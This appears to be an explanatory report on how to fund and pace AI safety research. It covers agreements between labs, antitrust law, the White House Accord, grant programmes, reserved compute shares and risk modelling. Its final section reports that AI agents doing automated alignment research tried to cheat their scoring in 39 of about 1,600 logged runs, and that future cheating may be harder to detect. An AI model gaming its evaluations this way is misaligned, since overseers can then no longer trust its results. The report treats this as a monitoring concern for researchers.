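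The first rule would slow capability research without producing any safety research, and would leave the company with more computing power to sell. An agreement to slow down therefore has to specify what companies do with the resources it frees. The minimum shares do this, and would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. The risk limit addresses the danger most directly, but it is the hardest to check and isn't especially strict. A company that ran a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every month for 18 months would have about a 17 percent chance of causing one.

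Gan mainly argues that the value of extra time depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In his scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows unless safety research made it safer. Bringing it within the limit would mean halving the danger nearly six times. With all of a company's computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months in total. Rivals are close enough that development can last no more than 30 months. If safety research were half as productive as he assumes, it would need 34 months, and no schedule could meet both the danger limit and the 30-month deadline.

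Gan finds that if safety research is productive enough, a company could do it first and then start its original development schedule later. Because computing power quadruples every year in his scenario, a company that started a year late would need only an eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half, and could use more for safety. In one version, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. Like the numbers in his racing model, these depend on the AI Futures Project's scenario, so they are better for comparing rules than for predicting what any rule would achieve.

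### Competition law

Competition law is a serious obstacle to such agreements. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat a pacing agreement as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. It adds that existing protections, including a law on joint research, cover only part of the risk.

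Joint safety research is easier to defend than an agreement on speed. In the earlier example, no company would alone spend $150 million on research that saved each of the five companies $100 million. If they shared the cost, each would pay $30 million and gain a net $70 million. American agencies took a favourable view of similar cooperation in a 2014 statement on cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement covers sharing technical information about threats but doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

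Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson criticised the request, saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Justice Department officials were more open to safety cooperation and reportedly considered new guidance, but also doubted that companies needed an exemption.

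Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify agreements that suppress competition. Another doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a Supreme Court case that rejected public safety as a justification for engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts, so their views may not be typical of the profession.

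The suspicion of a cartel is reasonable. Companies that agreed to slow down could spend less on research, charge more for existing models and face fewer new competitors, without doing any extra safety research. A government could require them to spend the savings on safety and publish the results, which would reduce how much they could profit from the agreement. Amodei himself thinks regulation is the most effective way to pace development, because it would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. A law that set the pace would also remove the need for a private agreement.

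### The White House Accord

The agreement that American companies did sign avoids the question of speed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists its four layers of oversight:

- controls on models during training and use, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems;
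- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Each company can therefore choose an auditor it likes and a test it expects to pass. The board committee is useful because it gives a safety team someone to appeal to above the managers who control its budget. But the four layers concern supervising models, and a company could comply with all of them without spending more on research.

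The signatories accepted that the accord's measures might later become law. The government's next step is a report on AI's risks and opportunities from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump announced on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the report is due within 120 days, which would be about the start of February 2027.

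## Funding safety research that the market does not buy

Liability, audits and agreements between rivals are all meant to give companies a financial reason to do safety research. A government or donor can also pay for the research directly, and a regulator can make companies reserve money or computing power for it. These approaches could support even research that earns a company almost nothing. But someone has to decide what to study and judge whether the money was well spent.

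### Five ways to pay

Grants from governments or philanthropists are the most familiar way to fund this research. A subsidy, such as a tax credit, refunds part of what a company spends on research. A prize goes to whoever solves a stated problem. In an advance purchase commitment, the funder promises to buy a product at a fixed price if someone develops it to an agreed standard.

| Method | Who chooses the problem | Who pays for failure | What the payer has to verify |
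|---|---|---|---|
| Public grant | Researchers propose, officials and reviewers select | Taxpayers | That the plan and the team are good |
| Philanthropic grant | Researchers propose, the donor selects | The donor | The same, by the donor's own standards |
| Subsidy | The company | The company and taxpayers | That the money went to safety research |
| Prize | The payer | The competing teams | That an entry solves the problem |
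| Purchase commitment | The payer | The developer | That the product meets the standard |

Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of success. A grant-maker pays the $1 million and accepts that the project will probably fail. A prize would have to be at least $5 million for a team to break even on average, and more if several teams compete. The prize funder keeps its money if every team fails, but each team has to find $1 million first, which is easier for a frontier company than for a university.

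Prizes and purchase commitments also need a clear test of who has succeeded. A government could offer to buy a tool that blocks 99 percent of prompt-injection attacks in a secret test. It couldn't write a test for finding a fault nobody has thought of. A thorough search that found nothing would win no prize, but a grant can pay for it. Prizes make more sense for a tool that people can test but no customer would buy, such as one that stops a model from helping to make weapons.

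Subsidies leave the choice of project to the company. In the earlier example, a safety tool cost 10 and brought in 9, while a feature at the same cost brought in 20. A subsidy of 1 would let the company break even on the tool. But if both projects needed the same engineers, the company would choose the tool only for a subsidy of more than 11, which is more than the tool costs. If someone else could build the tool, the government would do better to pay them instead.

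Philanthropists can fund an unusual idea without having to justify it to voters, but a few donors who share one view of AI's risks will tend to neglect the same problems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) tries to give public and private funders a common list of research priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of competing frontier companies. They think research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, at least where it doesn't touch trade secrets.

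### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched a grant programme called the Alignment Project in July 2025. The institute announced the first awards in February 2026 in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 teams applied. The institute helped 101 shortlisted teams improve their plans, then funded 60 after expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

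One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it is less likely to deceive anyone. This is safety by design, a subject that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. Another grant pays economists at Yale and MIT to study the rules and incentives around deployed AI systems. At least in its choice of subjects, the fund seems to be paying for research that the market would not.

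The fund's £27 million, which GovCon Exec gives as "more than $36.3 million", is small compared with Anthropic's spending on computing power. Based on Tom's Hardware's estimate, Anthropic's computing power for research and internal use cost about $33 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the whole fund would have paid for little more than one day. The fund is also about a tenth of the $360 million that Anthropic may have spent on computing power for safety research over the same six months.

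This comparison is a little unfair, because a mathematician with a £450,000 grant (the average, if the 60 projects share the whole fund) may need hardly any computing power. But the fund can't support many experiments on the largest models. DIGIT reported that the launch offer included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, which Anthropic would have used up in about five hours. Other British programmes add little by comparison. ARIA's £59 million for safety by design is about twice the size of the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, a total of £4 million at most, for protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on.

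Companies pay for part of the Alignment Project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also funders. A joint fund reduces free-riding, but it gives companies a stake in research that might embarrass them, which makes independent reviewers important.

The February announcement promised another round of applications in the summer. By August, the programme's website said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Someone thinking of leaving another field to work on alignment would probably want more certainty about future funding.

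### What outside researchers need besides money

A grant can pay for a researcher's time, but it can't provide the records of how people use ChatGPT. Strauss and colleagues point out that businesses that build on a company's model may not have the safeguards in the company's own app, and that there is little or no published research on how many add their own. An outsider who tests only the underlying model may therefore learn little about what a bank's customers see when they use a product built on it.

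Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers structured access to records from deployed systems, including conversation logs, step-by-step traces of what the software did, and business figures. Companies already use monitoring software to collect these records, so they could give approved researchers access through a standard interface. A medical researcher, for example, could get totals for how often a chatbot gave advice about drug doses and how often it recommended seeing a doctor, without reading anyone's conversation.

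Because shared logs could lead to lawsuits, they think this access will probably require liability safe harbours, which are legal protections for people who follow agreed rules. Researchers also need protection, because testing whether a model will help with a crime looks much like trying to commit one, and a company could close the tester's account. Academic partnerships often require the company's approval before publication, and companies are least likely to approve embarrassing results.

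If a safe harbour excused companies from liability for harm in return for sharing data, they would have less reason to prevent that harm. A narrower law could keep the shared data out of court but let victims sue with other evidence. Some victims would still lose cases they could have won with the data, so the law would be justified only if it led to enough useful research to outweigh those losses.

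### Reserving a share

Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and others for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Reserving a share in this way doesn't depend on donors or on the size of a government's budget. A third of Anthropic's estimated spending on research computing power in the first half of 2026 would be almost $2 billion, five or six times what it seems to have spent on safety. The true gap could be smaller, because the proposal also covers ethical use and spending on things other than computing power.

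A commitment to spend a share of computing power on safety means little until someone defines what counts toward it, as the dispute over OpenAI's 20 percent pledge showed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the minimum shares described earlier, 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, as examples. A company could meet the safety minimum by donating computing power to outside non-profits.

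A company could also try to meet the requirement by relabelling capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably tell the two apart, so it would require companies to publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code of everything they run on the safety share. A company that secretly did capability research there would pay for all of it and then have to give the results to its competitors.

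Researchers who have to publish their work might avoid testing the company's real production code, because they would have to reveal it. Their results might then be less relevant to the systems people use. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies hide some details, such as a model's architecture, and having auditors with full access check that the companies publish any capability gains. It would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted all of it on capability research, and raise the figure as the rules improved.

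Anthropic's safety research took perhaps 4 percent of its total computing power in the first half of 2026. A 5 percent minimum would require only slightly more than the company already does, plus publication, while 25 percent would require about six times as much. The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals in less than a week and calls them tentative. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests incentives that would take effect once automated AI research passed a set danger threshold. These would move resources out of the risky work and into either making that research safer or spreading existing AI more widely.

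### Who should give up the computing power

Giving safety research more chips leaves fewer for customers or capability research. Gan models this choice for one company under a regulator. The company starts with 50 percent of its computing power on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on customers, and develops far more capable AI over 18 months. The regulator wants to minimise the risk of catastrophe, but customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have had during those 18 months, and no stage of development may arrive more than a year late.

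Moving chips from customers to safety research immediately reduces the services customers receive but does not delay model development. Each percentage point moved from capability research instead delays the final model by about three days. This gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new capability arrives, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous level. On balance, a point from capability research reduces risk about 25 percent more than a point from customers. However, customers then wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will free up when it finishes.

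How much that wait costs depends on how much of the freed computing power customers could use. The table gives the reduction in hazard (Gan's measure of accumulated risk) for each unit of service that customers lose:

| Customers' share after development ends | Chips taken from customers | Chips taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (they can use all that is freed) | 0.084 | 0.062 |
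| 45% (they can use none of it) | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The two sources, customers and capability research, are equally good when customers would end up with 63.5 percent of the computing power, which Gan calls the funding threshold. If customers would get more than that, taking chips from them now does less harm than delay. If they would get less, capability research should give up some chips too.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of the computing power, slowing it causes so little delay that safety research should take its computing power from there, regardless of what customers could use later. Gan notes that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that capability research should give up the computing power. But that figure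 includes free users. Tom's Hardware's estimate without them is at least 66 percent, and excluding safety research as well leaves about 62 percent. Anthropic may therefore be above or below the threshold, as Gan acknowledges.

If the computing power for extra safety research comes from the customers' share, that share can fall from 45 to 35.2 percent, which raises safety's share to 14.8 percent. Gan assumes that the value of the service grows with the square root of the computing power behind it, and √(35.2/45) is about 0.885, so customers lose the permitted 11.5 percent of that value. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. It falls to 51 percent if the company does most of the extra safety research early, giving safety more than a third of its computing power at first and returning to 5 percent by the halfway point. The early start helps because early discoveries reduce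 all the later risks, and because customers give up less value while the models are still weak.

The fall from 75 to 51 percent depends on the numbers Gan put in and is not a forecast. The AI Futures Project gave the 75 percent only "for the sake of example", along with about 40 percent under strict risk limits. Gan treats the 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to work out how productive safety research must be. If he starts from 25 percent instead of 75, the probability falls to 14 percent. The funding threshold is 63.5 percent in both cases, so the model is more useful for deciding where the chips should come from than for predicting how many disasters they would prevent.

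Gan also assumes that half of what safety researchers learn needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of that power, so returns diminish. On these assumptions, nearly tripling safety's share, from 5 to 14.8 percent, speeds up learning by only about 36 percent. If some safety problems need a minimum number of large experiments before anyone learns anything, the first additional chips could achieve less than these assumptions imply, and later ones more.

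### How extra money could buy little extra safety

Safety research can speed up capability research even when everyone labels it honestly. One Alignment Project grant went to physicists at Stanford who want to make AI training more predictable and so easier to steer toward safe results. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, a frontier company could use the change to build a more capable model sooner.

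Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much this matters to a regulator that must fix the shares in advance. In the cases he tried where safety work didn't advance capability, not knowing how productive it would be raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points. When safety work might also advance capability, the largest increase was 5.9 points. Safety work that advances capability delays development less, so a regulator that knew about this effect could have chosen a larger share for safety. It may therefore be worth spending some research money to find out which safety projects also advance capability.

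Public money can also replace company money. Suppose a company plans to spend $20 million on detecting deception, and a government then gives a university $10 million for the same work. The company could cut its own budget by $10 million and use the university's results. Total spending would still be $20 million, but taxpayers would pay half of it. This risk is greatest for research that companies would have done anyway, and smallest for neglected subjects such as safety by design.

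A funder could ask companies to show that they haven't cut their own spending on safety research, but few publish the figures. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* notes that Anthropic's draft prospectus didn't reveal what the company spends on it. A reserved share adds to safety research only if it exceeds the share a company already spends, so a 5 percent minimum would change nothing at a company already spending 10 percent.

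The draft prospectus also lists skilled researchers among the resources that safety research and model development compete for. If only 100 people could do a certain kind of work and each earned $300,000 a year, raising the budget from $30 million to $45 million might only raise their pay to $450,000. The Alignment Project's experience is mildly encouraging, because it turned down 41 proposals that it had thought good enough to shortlist. This suggests that it ran out of money before it ran out of capable applicants, though some of the 41 may have failed the detailed review. It also funded people from mathematics, economics and cognitive science, who add to the supply of safety researchers if they stay in the field.

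Even successful safety research prevents harm only if companies use it. The Singapore Consensus says existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. On sexual images of children, for example, it describes the science as fairly mature and the main obstacles as getting companies to adopt common standards and making safeguards hard to remove. A law would probably do more about that than a grant for more research.

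### Safety research by AI agents

If AI agents could do safety research, a shortage of researchers would matter less and computing power might become the main constraint. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment from a fellowship programme at Anthropic on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research and proposed ways to train the fault out of a small model. The agents trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, checked its score, and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

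Each method was scored on several benchmarks by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. If a method closed 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 40 percent on another, its overall score was √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60 percent. A method that failed to improve the model's result on one of the benchmarks scored zero overall, so the agents couldn't succeed by concentrating on an easy one.

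The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea on each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20 percent. But the human figure is an average over six researchers, and the best agent method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. The researchers also could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

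The cost difference is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a researcher earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, less than a researcher's pay for one day. About 150 half-hour training runs add about 75 hours on one chip, plus time for scoring. For this kind of problem on small models, salaries and computing power would not be much of an obstacle, even for a university.

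For experiments on the largest models, a reserved share of computing power or access to the model would help far more than a grant for salaries. In one such experiment, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. Few outsiders have the chips to train a model of that size repeatedly, and none can train Opus 4.8 without Anthropic's permission.

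Anthropic's safety researchers already seem to rely heavily on agents. The Indian Express reports that in the July week for which Anthropic labelled its computing work, safety took 12 percent of the computing power for AI-driven research, twice its share of research computing power overall. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suspected that automation would help safety research less than other research. The July figures don't refute this, since safety researchers could use agents more without learning more from them, but the figures do suggest that these researchers have found many uses for agents.

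The agents worked only on faults that people had already found and written benchmarks for. Anthropic acknowledges that some faults may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. People also have to be able to trust the results. A monitoring program found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, and Anthropic doubts that such attempts will be as easy to spot in future models.

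More computing power would therefore speed up work on faults that people can already measure, which are also the ones that customers and regulators can ask companies to fix. It would help less in finding unknown faults, because people still have to work out what to look for. Public and philanthropic grants are probably most useful for that search, because they can pay for it before anyone knows whether it will find something.
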